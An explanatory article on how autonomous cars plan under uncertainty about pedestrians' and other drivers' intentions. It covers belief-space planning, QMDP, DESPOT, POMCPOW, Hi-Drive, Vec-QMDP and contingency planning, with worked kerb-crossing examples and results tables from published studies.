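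Cars usually get more than one look, though. Suppose the car can make a second 95% accurate observation, again at a cost of 1, and its errors are independent of the first. Slowing then has an expected cost of only 3.2, so it becomes better than stopping. But the errors in looks a fraction of a second apart are rarely independent, so the real benefit would be smaller.

The best action also depends on the initial belief. If $p$ is the probability that she crosses, going costs $1000p$, stopping costs 6, and slowing for a 99% accurate observation costs $1.06 + 15.88p$. Each plan's cost is a straight line in $p$, and the best plan is the one with the lowest line at that $p$. The car should go if $p$ is below about 0.1%, slow between 0.1% and 31%, and stop above that. With the 95% accurate observation, slowing is best only between about 0.14% and 8.5%. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the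 best value over any fixed number of steps has this form, with one line (or flat surface, if there are more possibilities) for each useful plan.

A car that acts on the most likely intention changes its decision when the probability that the pedestrian will cross passes 50%. In this example, the probabilities that matter most for deciding whether to go are well below 1%. Calibration errors are hardest to detect in that range because so few of those pedestrians cross.

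### The QMDP shortcut

Much of the difficulty in planning over beliefs comes from working out what the car might know later. A shortcut called QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995) introduced in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, avoids this by assuming that everything becomes known after one step. It first works out the value $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$ of each action in each state as if the car could see the state, then averages those values using the current belief:

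$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$$

For the pedestrian at the kerb, QMDP assumes that after slowing, the car will stop for the 10% who cross and go for the 90% who don't. Slowing therefore has a cost of 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.6, regardless of how accurate the observation is. QMDP selects slowing whether the observation is 95% or 99% accurate, but slowing is the right choice only at 99%.

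QMDP is always optimistic in this way. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that it never undervalues a belief, which in this example means that it never overestimates a cost. The same paper corrects the idea that QMDP never chooses an action that gathers information. It can do so, but it takes no account of how much the car will learn. To see why that matters, suppose the car only gets a 95% observation by slowing, but can also edge forward at a cost of 2 for a clearer view that is right 99% of the time:

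| Choice | Real expected cost | QMDP's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Go now | 100 | 100 |
| Stop now | 6 | 6 |
| Slow, with a 95% observation | 6.84 | 1.6 |
| Edge forward, with a 99% observation | 3.65 | 2.6 |

Edging forward is the best choice, but QMDP selects slowing, which is worse than stopping at once. Edging forward carries an extra penalty of 1 but gives a better view. QMDP gives that view no extra value because it assumes that the poorer view from slowing will reveal everything.

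This may not matter much in ordinary traffic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) argues that a car doesn't need a special incentive to gather information, because it will learn more anyway as it moves towards its goal. The second look in the kerb example supports this, since it makes slowing the right choice again.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested how much this shortcut reduces performance in a 2020 simulation. The car had to cross from the right-hand lane of a four-lane freeway to the left-hand lane within a kilometre, among drivers with different hidden traits. The simplest planner assumed that everyone drove normally. It often reached the lane but caused many unsafe situations, such as hard braking. A better planner estimated each driver's traits and acted as if the average estimate were correct. When the traits were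 unrelated, so that a fast driver was as likely to be polite as rude, QMDP did much better than planning on the average, and a planner that accounted for uncertainty further into the future did much better than QMDP.

When a single level of aggressiveness determined all of a driver's traits, the three methods did about equally well. In that case, the driver's speed revealed most of what the car needed to know, so a single best guess was enough. An average is also a more sensible guess for traits than for many intentions, because a driver can be moderately aggressive but there is no useful average of crossing and not crossing.

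*Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) still uses QMDP, in a planner that needs 14 milliseconds or less. It scored 84.2 on the hardest set of scenes from nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, with simulated traffic that reacts to the car. HyP-DESPOT, which accounts for uncertainty further into the future, scored 82.8. But the new planner also explored about 150 times as many possible futures per millisecond, so the result doesn't show that QMDP's shortcut is harmless. Jin and colleagues say their main limitation is that the planner can't fully plan for active information gathering.

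### When only the intention is hidden

Another way to make the problem smaller is to keep probabilities only for what the sensors can't measure. Ong, Png and colleagues (2009), in *POMDPs for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, separated the parts of the state that a robot can observe fully from the parts it can't. If a car has 100 possible combinations of position and speed, and a pedestrian has 200 possible positions and four possible destinations, an ordinary POMDP has 80,000 states, each needing its own probability. If the sensors can measure everything except the destination, only the four destinations need probabilities.

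Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues (2012), in *Intention-Aware Motion Planning*, applied this to driving, in simulation and on a robot golf cart. The pedestrian's goal $\theta$ was the only hidden variable. When she moved from $y$ to $y'$ while the car was at $x$, the belief changed to

$$b'(\theta) \propto P(y' \mid x, y, \theta)\,b(\theta)$$

so the goals that best explained her latest step gained probability. The simulated pedestrians were drawn towards their goals and kept away from the car.

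The experiment directly tested whether the likeliest intention is enough. Both planners updated their beliefs in the same way. One then took the action that would be best if the likeliest goal were certain, while the other used the full belief. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues adjusted the rewards so that both took roughly the same time to get past the pedestrian, and ran 4,500 simulations for each result. An accident meant that the car and the pedestrian came within a set distance of each other. These are some of the results:

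| Setting | Random variation | Accidents, likeliest goal | Accidents, full belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing | None | 4.8% | 0% |
| Zebra crossing | High, in the car's motion | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Lane where people may jaywalk | None | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Lane where people may jaywalk | Medium, in the pedestrian's motion | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Narrow lane between buildings | None | 1.6% | 0.07% |
| Narrow lane between buildings | High, in the pedestrian's motion | 4.0% | 3.2% |

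One run at the zebra crossing shows where the difference came from. The paths to the pedestrian's two possible goals were the same until she reached the kerb after five seconds, so the car's belief was still close to 50/50. The planner that used only the most likely goal assumed she wouldn't cross, which was very slightly more probable, and held its speed. A second later she was crossing, and the car could neither stop nor get past in time. The full-belief planner had the same information at five seconds, but it accelerated, which was safe whether or not she meant to cross, and the car passed before she could reach its path.

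That manoeuvre is less alarming than it sounds because the car's top speed was 2 metres per second, a fast walking pace. It also shows how much the car's behaviour depends on the reward, which didn't account for how a pedestrian feels when a car speeds up as she reaches the kerb.

The advantage mostly shrank as movement became more random. The difference between 6.1% and 5.9% is small enough to be chance. In the narrow lane with high noise, planning with the full belief reduced accidents but increased the average time from 18.4 to 21.9 seconds, so some of the improvement may have come from driving more cautiously. When people move unpredictably, many accidents happen because someone makes an unlikely move, and keeping track of all the goals does little to prevent those.

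Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also simulated a junction without signals, where the hidden intention was the other driver's style. They used four types:

- A distracted driver usually stopped before the junction, but had a 10% chance of not stopping.
- An oblivious driver sped up to 2 metres per second and ignored everyone else.
- An impatient driver sped up when the ego vehicle slowed, slowed when it sped up, and never came to a full stop.
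- An opportunistic driver behaved the same way, but would stop to avoid a collision.

Each result came from 10,000 runs. The planner that had to infer the style did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, while planners that assumed the wrong style usually did badly. Performance fell moderately when the other car's position appeared in a neighbouring grid square 30% of the time.

### When the model of people is wrong

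Those four drivers were easier to identify than real ones, because every driver in the test belonged to a type already on the planner's list. The basic theory has the same limitation, since Kaelbling and colleagues define the task as finding the best way to behave given "a complete and correct model" of the world, and nobody has such a model of pedestrians.

Bouton and colleagues deliberately gave their planner the wrong model of other drivers. In the model, cars held a constant speed or acceleration, while the simulated drivers reacted to one another. The planner's predictions were off by about 2 metres after 2.5 seconds. On right turns, it had no collisions in 1,000 simulations and crossed slightly faster than a simple rule that waited for a gap of 4.5 seconds. On left turns, it collided twice in 1,000 simulations, while the simple rule had no collisions. Bouton and colleagues think the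 faulty model may explain the collisions. Two collisions are very little evidence that the planner was less safe, and they chose the 4.5-second gap because it produced no collisions in their simulator. But planning over beliefs did not make the car safer in these tests than a rule that ignored intentions.

The kerb example illustrates how much a wrong model can raise the cost. If the car thinks its observation is right 99% of the time but it is really right only 90% of the time, slowing has a cost of 12.08. This is about twice the cost of stopping at once, but still far below the cost of 100 for assuming that the pedestrian will stay put.

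Sunberg and Kochenderfer found that planners did worse when real drivers varied more than the model assumed, but only slightly worse when drivers varied less. They therefore recommend assuming a wide range of behaviour. This doesn't help with kinds of behaviour that the model leaves out. They also acknowledge that their driver models were weak and ignored changing intentions.

A finite list can also lead the car to assign a high probability to a wrong intention, because Bayes' rule only compares the intentions on the list. Suppose the list contains "cross" and "keep walking", but the pedestrian is stepping into the road to open a car door. If her movement has a probability of 0.001 under "cross" and 0.0001 under "keep walking", and the car starts with equal probabilities for the two, it will now assign 91% to "cross", although neither intention explains what she is doing. It may then plan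 for her to continue to the other side, when she is about to stop in its path.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed that a robot should also estimate how well its model fits the person. They used a common model in which the probability of a movement $u$ from position $x$ is

$$P(u \mid x;\beta,\theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u;\theta)}}{\sum_{\tilde u} e^{\beta Q(x,\tilde u;\theta)}}$$

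where $Q$ measures how well the movement serves goal $\theta$. If $\beta$ is high, people nearly always take the best route. If it is zero, every movement is equally likely. When someone does something that no listed goal explains, Bayes' rule shifts belief towards low values of $\beta$, so the predictions spread out and the robot keeps further away.

They tested this by flying a simulated quadcopter around 48 recorded walks by 16 people. When people avoided a coffee spill that wasn't in the robot's model, adjusting $\beta$ generally kept the quadcopter further from them than a fixed high or low value did, and it still arrived sooner. When people walked to a goal that wasn't on the robot's list, the distances were similar, but the quadcopter arrived several seconds sooner with the adjusted $\beta$. Because the walks were recorded, nobody could react to the quadcopter. A car also moves much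 faster, so it has less time to detect that its model is failing. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) calculated how quickly a robot using this method could become 90% sure that its model didn't explain a person's behaviour. In its example, the fastest possible time ranged from 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, depending on where the person started. A car at 25 mph travels 10 to 30 metres in that time.

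*DriveMind* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list with several explanations of a scene that a vision-language model writes in ordinary language, such as that a slowing vehicle is yielding or preparing to turn. The model rates how well each explanation fits the latest images, the system adjusts their weights, and the model writes new ones if the old ones become too similar. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes, the system completed 54% of routes successfully, compared with 41% for a version that used a single explanation of the current scene. Its success rate in tests of giving way rose from 30% to 70%. Part of that gain may come from memory, since the simpler version also started afresh at each reasoning step.

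DriveMind also doesn't calculate the expected cost of each action. It blends its explanations into one weighted summary, which a second network turns into a path. Shi and colleagues say that the weights show relative support and are not calibrated probabilities, so a planner couldn't use them to distinguish a 0.1% chance that someone will cross from a 1% chance, as it must in the kerb example to decide whether to go or slow down.

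## How can a plan over beliefs be computed in time?

In the kerb example, the car took one more look and then had to decide, so two possible observations covered everything it could learn. A car in traffic gets new observations several times a second and can respond to each of them. A planner can lay out these possibilities as a belief tree. The root is the current belief. It has a branch for each action, each action has a branch for each thing the car might observe next, and each observation leads to an updated belief, where the branching starts again. With $|A|$ actions, $|Z|$ possible observations and a depth of $D$ steps, the number of beliefs is of the order of

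$$(|A| \times |Z|)^D$$

With three actions (accelerate, hold speed, brake) and only four possible observations, the tree has about 250,000 beliefs at the fifth step and 62 billion at the tenth. At three decisions a second, ten steps cover little more than three seconds of driving.

Working backwards through the whole tree with the Bellman equation would give the best action, but only if the tree were small enough to build. Sunberg and Kochenderfer note that POMDPs are PSPACE-complete even when the number of steps is limited. A fast exact method for large problems is therefore unlikely, so planners approximate the best action.

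### Solving it in advance

Before the car sets off, an offline solver computes a policy for the beliefs the car is likely to hold. On the road, the car only has to look up its action. The kerb policy, with its thresholds for going, slowing and stopping, has this form.

*SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) is the best-known offline solver. It relies on most beliefs never coming up. A robot that could be anywhere on a 10 × 10 grid has a belief made up of 100 probabilities, but if it acts sensibly it will hold only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Which fraction depends on the best policy, which isn't known in advance. SARSOP therefore follows promising actions to collect a sample of beliefs, improves the policy at those beliefs, discards the ones that only a poor action would lead to, and repeats. Kurniawati and colleagues showed that finding a suitable sample is the hard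 part, and that a near-optimal policy can then be computed in a manageable amount of time.

Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016), in *DESPOT*, compared SARSOP with their own online method, which had one second to choose each action. The problems were small games in which a robot chases a target (Tag) or looks for valuable rocks (Rock Sample). The last two columns give the average total reward, where higher is better:

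| Problem | States | Possible observations | SARSOP (offline) | DESPOT (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 870 | 30 | −6.03 | −6.23 |
| Rock Sample, small | 12,544 | 3 | 21.47 | 20.93 |
| Laser Tag | 4,830 | About 1.5 million | Out of memory | −8.45 |
| Rock Sample, large | 7.4 million | 3 | Out of memory | 18.64 |

SARSOP was slightly better on the problems it could handle. Planning on real streets is a far larger problem than any of these, and an offline policy also can't deal with an obstacle missing from its model. The robot golf cart that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tested in 2012 used an offline policy to choose an action for each pedestrian separately, then took the most cautious one. Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd*, switched to an online search with DESPOT, which let the cart consider several pedestrians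 together.

### How DESPOT searches

An online planner plans only from the car's current belief. DESPOT first draws a fixed number of scenarios from that belief, 500 in most of Ye and colleagues' tests. Each scenario has a definite starting state, including an intention for every person, and a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 that determine all later chance events. If a pedestrian has a 10% chance of intending to cross, she intends to in about 50 of the 500 scenarios. If people like her hesitate 20% of the time, she hesitates at any step whose random number is below 0.2. A scenario and a sequence of actions therefore lead to only one future, and DESPOT tests every plan on the same scenarios.

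The planner then builds a tree with every action in it, but only those observations that occur in the scenarios. With $K$ scenarios, the number of beliefs falls to the order of

$$|A|^D \times K$$

With three actions, ten steps and 500 scenarios, the tree has about 30 million nodes instead of 62 billion. Its size no longer depends on the number of possible observations.

Scenarios that have produced the same observations stay together in the tree, and the planner must choose one action for all of them. Suppose a pedestrian crosses in one scenario and doesn't in another, but stands still for the first second in both. The plan can't brake in one and accelerate in the other until the pedestrian moves in one of them. An older method, hindsight optimization, solves each scenario separately. Like QMDP, it overestimates how well the car can do, because it plans as if the car knew which scenario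 it was in.

Thirty million beliefs are still too many to evaluate in a fraction of a second, so DESPOT builds only the promising parts of the tree. For each belief, it keeps a lower and an upper bound on the reward the car can expect. On the golf cart, the lower bound came from simulating a simple rule that braked or accelerated depending on the distance to the nearest pedestrian, since the best policy must do at least as well as this rule. The upper bound assumed that, unless the cart hit someone in a scenario, it could drive to its destination at full speed with nobody around.

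The search repeatedly follows the action with the highest upper bound, then the observation that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty. It adds new beliefs at the end of that path and passes the improved bounds back to the root. If braking is worth at least −8 and accelerating at most −20, the search never explores accelerating. It stops when the bounds at the root are close together or time runs out, so it always has an answer ready. The car carries out only the first action of the plan. Then it observes the result, updates its belief and searches again.

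A detailed plan can fit the 500 sampled futures too closely and do badly in others. To prevent this, DESPOT maximizes

$$\hat V_\pi(b_0) - \lambda |\pi|$$

where $\hat V_\pi(b_0)$ is the policy's average reward over the scenarios, $|\pi|$ is the number of decision points in it, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. Ye and colleagues proved that the number of scenarios needed grows roughly in line with the size of a good policy, but only with the logarithm of the number of actions and observations. DESPOT should therefore work well whenever a fairly simple policy is close to the best.

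This guarantee applies to average reward, and the possible error grows with the size of the largest reward or penalty. It is therefore weak for rare events with large penalties. In the kerb example, the car should slow down once the probability of crossing exceeds about 0.1%. At that probability, there is a 61% chance that none of 500 scenarios contains a pedestrian who crosses. With 64 scenarios, the number used in some newer driving planners, the chance is 94%.

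### A golf cart in a crowd

Bai and colleagues tested their golf cart in a busy plaza of about 70 by 60 metres at the National University of Singapore. The cart drove at up to 1.5 metres per second, a walking pace, and braked automatically if anyone came within half a metre. Each pedestrian's goal was hidden and could be one of several doorways, a bus stop or standing still. The planner searched for a new speed three times a second, looking up to 90 steps (30 seconds) ahead and accounting for the six nearest pedestrians. Even after rounding, the cart could receive about $10^{31}$ different observations.

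In one run, a man walking across the plaza slowed and stopped to make a phone call. Standing still became his most probable intention, but the cart kept slowing down because he might still have walked into its path. It accelerated past him only once the probability that he was standing still was high enough. A cart that acted only on the most likely intention would have sped up earlier.

Bai and colleagues ran more than 10,000 simulated trials to measure the benefit. They defined a near miss as passing within half a metre of someone at more than 1 metre per second.

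| | Belief planning | Reactive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 0.43% | 1.92% |
| Average journey | 38.6 s | 48.4 s |
| Total change in speed | 6.31 m/s | 7.85 m/s |

The planner was safer, faster and smoother than the reactive controller, which is unusual because planners often gain safety by giving up speed. But the controller was a weak baseline. It used the same distance rule that supplied DESPOT's lower bound, so it did not consider where people were going and braked as readily for those walking away as for those approaching. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this and refer readers to the 2012 golf-cart tests for stronger baselines, against which the advantage of planning with the full belief was often much smaller.

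The simulated pedestrians replayed recorded walks, so they couldn't step aside or wait for the cart. Bai and colleagues consider this a minor problem because their planner didn't count on people reacting. That makes the comparison reasonably fair, but the near-miss rates may not carry over to a real plaza, where people watch where they're going. Speed matters too, because a car at 25 mph would travel 3.7 metres between plans at this rate.

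### Measurements that never repeat

DESPOT keeps scenarios together only if they produce exactly the same observation. Real measurements of position and speed are continuous, so two scenarios almost never match to the last decimal place. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, showed what goes wrong. They started from POMCP, an online solver from 2010 that builds its tree from thousands of random simulations. At each belief, POMCP tries the action with the highest value of

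$$Q(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N_a}}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average result of action $a$ so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries, and $c$ sets how readily the search tries neglected actions. With continuous observations, every simulation creates a new branch and none goes down an existing one, so the tree never gets past its first layer.

Progressive widening is a partial fix that allows only $kN^\alpha$ branches after $N$ visits and sends later simulations down existing ones. With the values from the 2020 freeway study, $k = 4.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a belief visited 1,000 times has about nine branches. This lets the tree grow deeper, but each branch still contains only the simulated state that created it. If that state included a driver who yields, the planner plans from there on as if the driver were certain to yield. Sunberg and Kochenderfer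 proved that a version of this method converges to the QMDP solution as simulations increase, and so assigns no value to gathering information.

Their own algorithm, POMCPOW, lets many simulated states share a branch and weights each by how likely it was to produce that branch's observation. Suppose the observation is that a driver brakes at 1.0 metre per second squared. One simulation contains a yielding driver, with expected braking of 1.2, and another contains a driver who doesn't yield, with expected braking of zero. If measurements typically vary by 0.5, the yielding driver gets a weight of 87% and the other gets 13%. The planner therefore treats the driver as probably yielding but still accounts for the other possibility. The belief becomes more detailed as the search returns to it.

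In one of Sunberg and Kochenderfer's tests, an agent has to stop exactly at position 0 but can only see well near position 10, so it should first move away from the goal to find out where it is. POMCPOW scored 56.1 on average, while QMDP scored −6.4 and DESPOT −6.8 because both headed straight for the goal. In a simulated lane-change task, however, DESPOT scored 36.0 and POMCPOW 30.9. Their explanation is that a car on a freeway learns about other drivers just by being there, so searching deeper helps more than keeping detailed beliefs.

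Rounding the observations is a simpler remedy. It raised DESPOT's score in the position test to 54.2, and Bai and colleagues rounded positions to half a metre on the golf cart. Rounding probably works less well in a crowd, because two scenarios share a branch only if each of the six pedestrians is in the same half-metre square in both scenarios at every step. After a few steps, many scenarios may be alone on their branches, and from then on the planner treats the pedestrians' intentions in those scenarios as known.

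### Five ways to treat a driver's traits

The freeway lane-change study, whose main comparison between planners came up earlier, used POMCPOW to test how much of this effort pays off. All five planners used the same kind of tree search and differed only in what they assumed about other drivers:

| Planner | Assumption about traits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour | Every driver is average | Often reached the lane, but with many unsafe situations |
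| Naive | Traits change at random at every step, so watching teaches nothing | Could be very safe, but never reached the lane more than 80% of the time |
| Average estimate | Each driver's traits equal the current best estimate | Usually better than the first two, but still overconfident |
| QMDP | Traits are uncertain now and known after one step | Better than the average estimate when traits were unrelated |
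| POMCPOW | Traits become clearer only as observations arrive | Best when traits were unrelated |

Sunberg and Kochenderfer ran each planner with five weights on safety and simulated 5,000 trips for each weight. This let them compare curves of safety against success instead of single points. Compared with the first two planners, POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half. They counted a situation as unsafe if any car on the road braked harder than 4 metres per second squared or slowed to below 15 metres per second. Because they built the simulation so that cars could not crash, the results don't measure collision risk.

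POMCPOW's advantage shrank steadily as driver traits became more correlated, and disappeared when the correlation was strong. The most aggressive drivers wanted to travel at 38.9 metres per second, kept a gap of one second and ignored other drivers' convenience when changing lanes. The most timid wanted 27.8 metres per second, kept two seconds and were fully considerate. When these traits are strongly correlated, the belief narrows almost to a single point before the car has to rely on it, so a tree designed to carry uncertainty forward has little benefit. When the traits are independent, the car may need several more steps to find out how considerate a driver is. Real drivers' traits presumably fall somewhere between independence and strong correlation, but these simulations can't show where.

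Planners that used the average estimate or assumed normal drivers sometimes had more trips with an unsafe situation when the penalty for such situations was raised. Hard braking per kilometre still went down, so Sunberg and Kochenderfer suggest that the car drove more cautiously, stayed on the road longer and met more situations that its poor model couldn't predict.

Up to this point, the planners were given the correct distribution of traits among drivers. When Sunberg and Kochenderfer gave them the wrong correlation between traits, performance fell only a little. It fell more when drivers varied more than the model assumed. These tests went as far as doubling the range, so that drivers kept gaps of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds when the model assumed 1 to 2. Harder traffic explains only part of the loss, because the planners also fell further behind one that was given every driver's traits.

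### Making the problem smaller

The golf cart's planner chose a path first, then used the belief search only to choose the cart's speed along it, which left three actions per step. Searching over seven steering angles as well would have multiplied the number of ten-step action sequences by about 280 million.

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *LeTS-Drive*, argue that this separation restricts the car too much in dense crowds, because good drivers often steer and accelerate together to get past someone. Their planner searches over steering and acceleration together, and uses two neural networks to keep the search manageable. They trained the networks on simulated drives through crowds by a planner of the golf-cart type. One network suggests which actions to explore. The other estimates the value of a belief, so the search doesn't have to build the tree below it. The approach resembles AlphaGo's,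 except that the car can't search over the moves of 20 pedestrians as a Go program searches over one opponent's.

LeTS-Drive predicts pedestrians' moves with PORCA, a 2018 model in which each person walks towards a goal and adjusts course to avoid collisions. Pedestrians share responsibility for avoiding each other, but a car and a pedestrian take different shares because they can't manoeuvre equally well. The search tree can therefore include people making room for the car, which the golf cart's model left out. In simulation, the combined system beat both the search alone and the networks alone, including in places it hadn't trained on. The search can correct a network's mistakes over the next few steps, but it relies on the network to estimate the value of anything further ahead. Networks can also supply the belief itself, as the learned memory of Huang and colleagues does.

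Two other planners, MPDM (multi-policy decision-making, 2015) and EPSILON (2021), avoid searching most of the tree. MPDM compares a few complete policies, such as staying in the lane or moving left, and EPSILON compares a few action sequences. Each simulates its options against samples of what other drivers might do and picks the one with the best average result. With three options and 64 samples, a planner runs only 192 simulations, however far ahead it plans.

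According to *BoT-Drive* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), the drawback of these methods is that they never update the belief inside the plan. They therefore assign no value to learning something later, which can make them too cautious. For example, such a planner would not edge towards the next lane to find out whether a driver there will make room.

### Hi-Drive

*BoT-Drive* describes a planner that later work calls Hi-Drive. The planner uses the same few driver models, for following a lane and for changing lanes to the left or right, both as the possible intentions of other drivers and as the actions available to the ego vehicle.

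Hi-Drive infers intentions by running a separate particle filter for each model. Each filter estimates the driver's style as if its model were correct. Style means the driver's preferred speed in the lane-following model and how gradually the driver changes lanes in the lane-changing model. Hi-Drive then uses Bayes' rule to shift belief towards the model whose filter best predicted the driver's latest movement.

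The ego vehicle plans with macro-actions, long actions that last two seconds for following a lane and four for changing lanes. A plan that reaches nine seconds ahead contains at most five of them. With three actions to choose from each time, that gives at most 243 sequences, compared with about $3 \times 10^{21}$ if the vehicle chose every 0.2 seconds. The plan is coarser because the tree includes only the observations made at the end of each macro-action. Frequent replanning makes up for some of this.

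DESPOT chooses the manoeuvre, and a further step works out the exact trajectory. This step samples dangerous scenarios more often than they would occur, then weights the samples to correct for this. If a driver has a 2% chance of cutting in and the planner draws that case half the time, each cut-in counts for 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and every other case for 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The weighted average stays correct, and cut-ins reliably appear among the samples. This improves only the trajectory, because the search that chooses the manoeuvre still uses ordinary samples and can miss rare events.

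On nuPlan's 1,118 regular scenes, with traffic that reacted to the car, Hi-Drive collided in 0.81%, compared with 2.15% for PDM, which won the 2023 nuPlan competition. On the 272 hardest scenes, Hi-Drive scored 81.3 and PDM scored 76.1. That improvement came mostly from better progress, since Hi-Drive collided in 12 of those scenes (4.41%) and PDM in 13 (4.78%).

Jin, Zeng and colleagues also used 100 longer scenes recorded in Shanghai. These results are more useful for judging what belief planning contributes:

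| Planner | Collisions | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search on the most likely scenario | 2.0% | 42.8 s |
| MPDM | 1.9% | 42.4 s |
| Belief planning over manoeuvres only | 1.8% | 41.4 s |
| Hi-Drive without the extra dangerous scenarios | 1.0% | 41.4 s |
| Hi-Drive | 0% | 41.4 s |

Planning over beliefs about manoeuvres saved more than a second per trip but hardly reduced collisions. Most of the reduction in collisions came with the detailed trajectories and the deliberate sampling of dangerous cases. With only 100 scenes, though, differences of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance. A version of Hi-Drive that planned four seconds ahead instead of nine also avoided every collision, but missed its goal 1.1% of the time.

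### Searching in parallel

Jin, Zeng and colleagues gave 10 times a second as an example of how often Hi-Drive might replan. Some of the same researchers timed Hi-Drive for their 2026 paper on Vec-QMDP and found that it took 503 milliseconds per plan. A car at 25 mph travels 5.6 metres in that time. HyP-DESPOT, which shares the search among several processor cores, took 259 milliseconds. Vec-QMDP took 9 to 14 milliseconds, or 65 including the time needed to predict other road users' movements.

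Vec-QMDP is fast because QMDP's assumption lets it search each scenario separately after the first action. It divides 64 scenarios among eight processor cores, and each core applies the same instruction to eight scenarios at once. Jin and colleagues avoided graphics processors, which slow down when one scenario calls for yielding and another for overtaking. Vec-QMDP explored futures 227 times as fast as Hi-Drive in light traffic and 1,073 times as fast in dense traffic. These timings come from a server processor, and earlier results for similar code suggest that a chip suitable for a car would take a little over twice as long.

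Hindsight optimization also uses separate searches, which make it too optimistic. To show that Vec-QMDP can still gather information, Jin and colleagues added a reward for reducing uncertainty and tested it on the large version of Rock Sample. It scored 16.8 with 4.2 milliseconds per decision, while DESPOT scored 13.4 with 661 milliseconds. But in 2016, Ye and colleagues had reported a score of 18.6 for DESPOT on a problem of that size, with one second per decision. The comparison may therefore understate what a full belief search can achieve with more time or better bounds.

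On nuPlan, Vec-QMDP's driving score stopped improving after about 14 milliseconds, even when Jin and colleagues allowed it 100. Computing time is no longer the main limit on this planner, at least in those scenes. A more likely limit is that the other road users in each scenario follow trajectories that a neural network predicted before the search began, so even a longer search can't show that a driver would slow down to let the car in.

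## How can a car keep its options open until an intention becomes clear?

A contingency plan usually branches only once, whereas the belief trees of DESPOT and POMCPOW branch whenever the car might observe something new. The plan starts with a shared segment, which the car drives whatever the people nearby intend, followed by a separate continuation for each intention. For the pedestrian at the kerb, the shared segment might be two seconds of gentle slowing, followed by a stop if she crosses or a return to full speed if she doesn't. The planner optimizes all three parts together, so the shared segment has to leave both continuations possible.

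A review by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the problem in roughly this form:

$$\min_{u} \sum_i w_i \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k^i, u_k^i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_k^i = u_k^j \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and all } k < k_b$$

Here $w_i$ is the probability of intention $i$, and $x_k^i$ and $u_k^i$ are the car's state and controls at step $k$ if that intention is the true one. The cost $c$ covers factors such as lost time and hard braking, and $k_b$ is the branching time. Each continuation must also avoid collisions and stay within the car's physical limits. The condition on the right works like DESPOT's rule of choosing one action for all scenarios that still look the same.

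Planning this way takes much less computation than searching a belief tree. Suppose the plan covers five seconds in quarter-second steps and branches after one second. With two intentions, the planner chooses 36 accelerations, 4 of them shared and 16 on each branch. Each can take any value the car is capable of, whereas the golf cart's planner had only three options.

The planner saves computation by assuming that the car learns nothing more about the intention until the branching time and knows it fully from then on. Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, compare this to QMDP and acknowledge that their planner, like QMDP, can't plan a movement in order to learn something.

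Zheng and colleagues point out that changing the branching time can turn a contingency plan into more familiar kinds of plan. If the branching time is zero, each intention has its own plan from the start, which makes sense only if the intention is already known. A planner that follows the most likely future treats the intention as known. If the branching time is later than the end of the plan, a single trajectory has to suit every future.

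Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, compared these approaches in 100 simulated merges with three other vehicles:

| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Average speed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest future only | 87% | 7% | 6% | 6.8 m/s | 36 ms |
| One trajectory for four futures | 87% | 13% | 0% | 6.4 m/s | 64 ms |
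| Four branches, one per future | 92% | 7% | 1% | 7.8 m/s | 233 ms |
| Two branches, after merging similar futures | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.2 m/s | 64 ms |

The first two planners merged equally often, but the one that planned only for the most likely future sometimes crashed, while the one whose plan had to suit every future more often abandoned the merge. With only 100 attempts, the difference between 92% and 96% could easily be due to chance. The simulated drivers also followed a simple car-following rule, so they were more predictable than real drivers.

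### How long the decision can wait

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (22 mph), 30 metres from a crosswalk where a pedestrian may step out. A car with speed $v$ and deceleration $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2a$. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary, the car needs 16.7 metres to stop, so it can drive on for 13.3 metres, or 1.33 seconds, before it has to decide. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop, it needs only 6.25 metres and can wait 2.38 seconds.

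These limits apply to a car that holds its speed. If it instead slows at 1 metre per second squared from the start, it can wait 2.25 seconds and still stop with ordinary braking. By then it has covered 20 metres and slowed to 7.7 metres per second, so it needs all of the remaining 10 metres to stop. Slowing early gives the car 0.92 seconds longer to observe the pedestrian. If she stays put, it speeds up again at the same rate and loses about half a second overall.

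Delays and safety margins shorten all these times. If 0.3 seconds pass between a pedestrian's first step and the car's brakes taking effect, the car has to decide 0.3 seconds earlier. The car that holds its speed loses another quarter of a second if it has to stop 2.5 metres short of the crosswalk.

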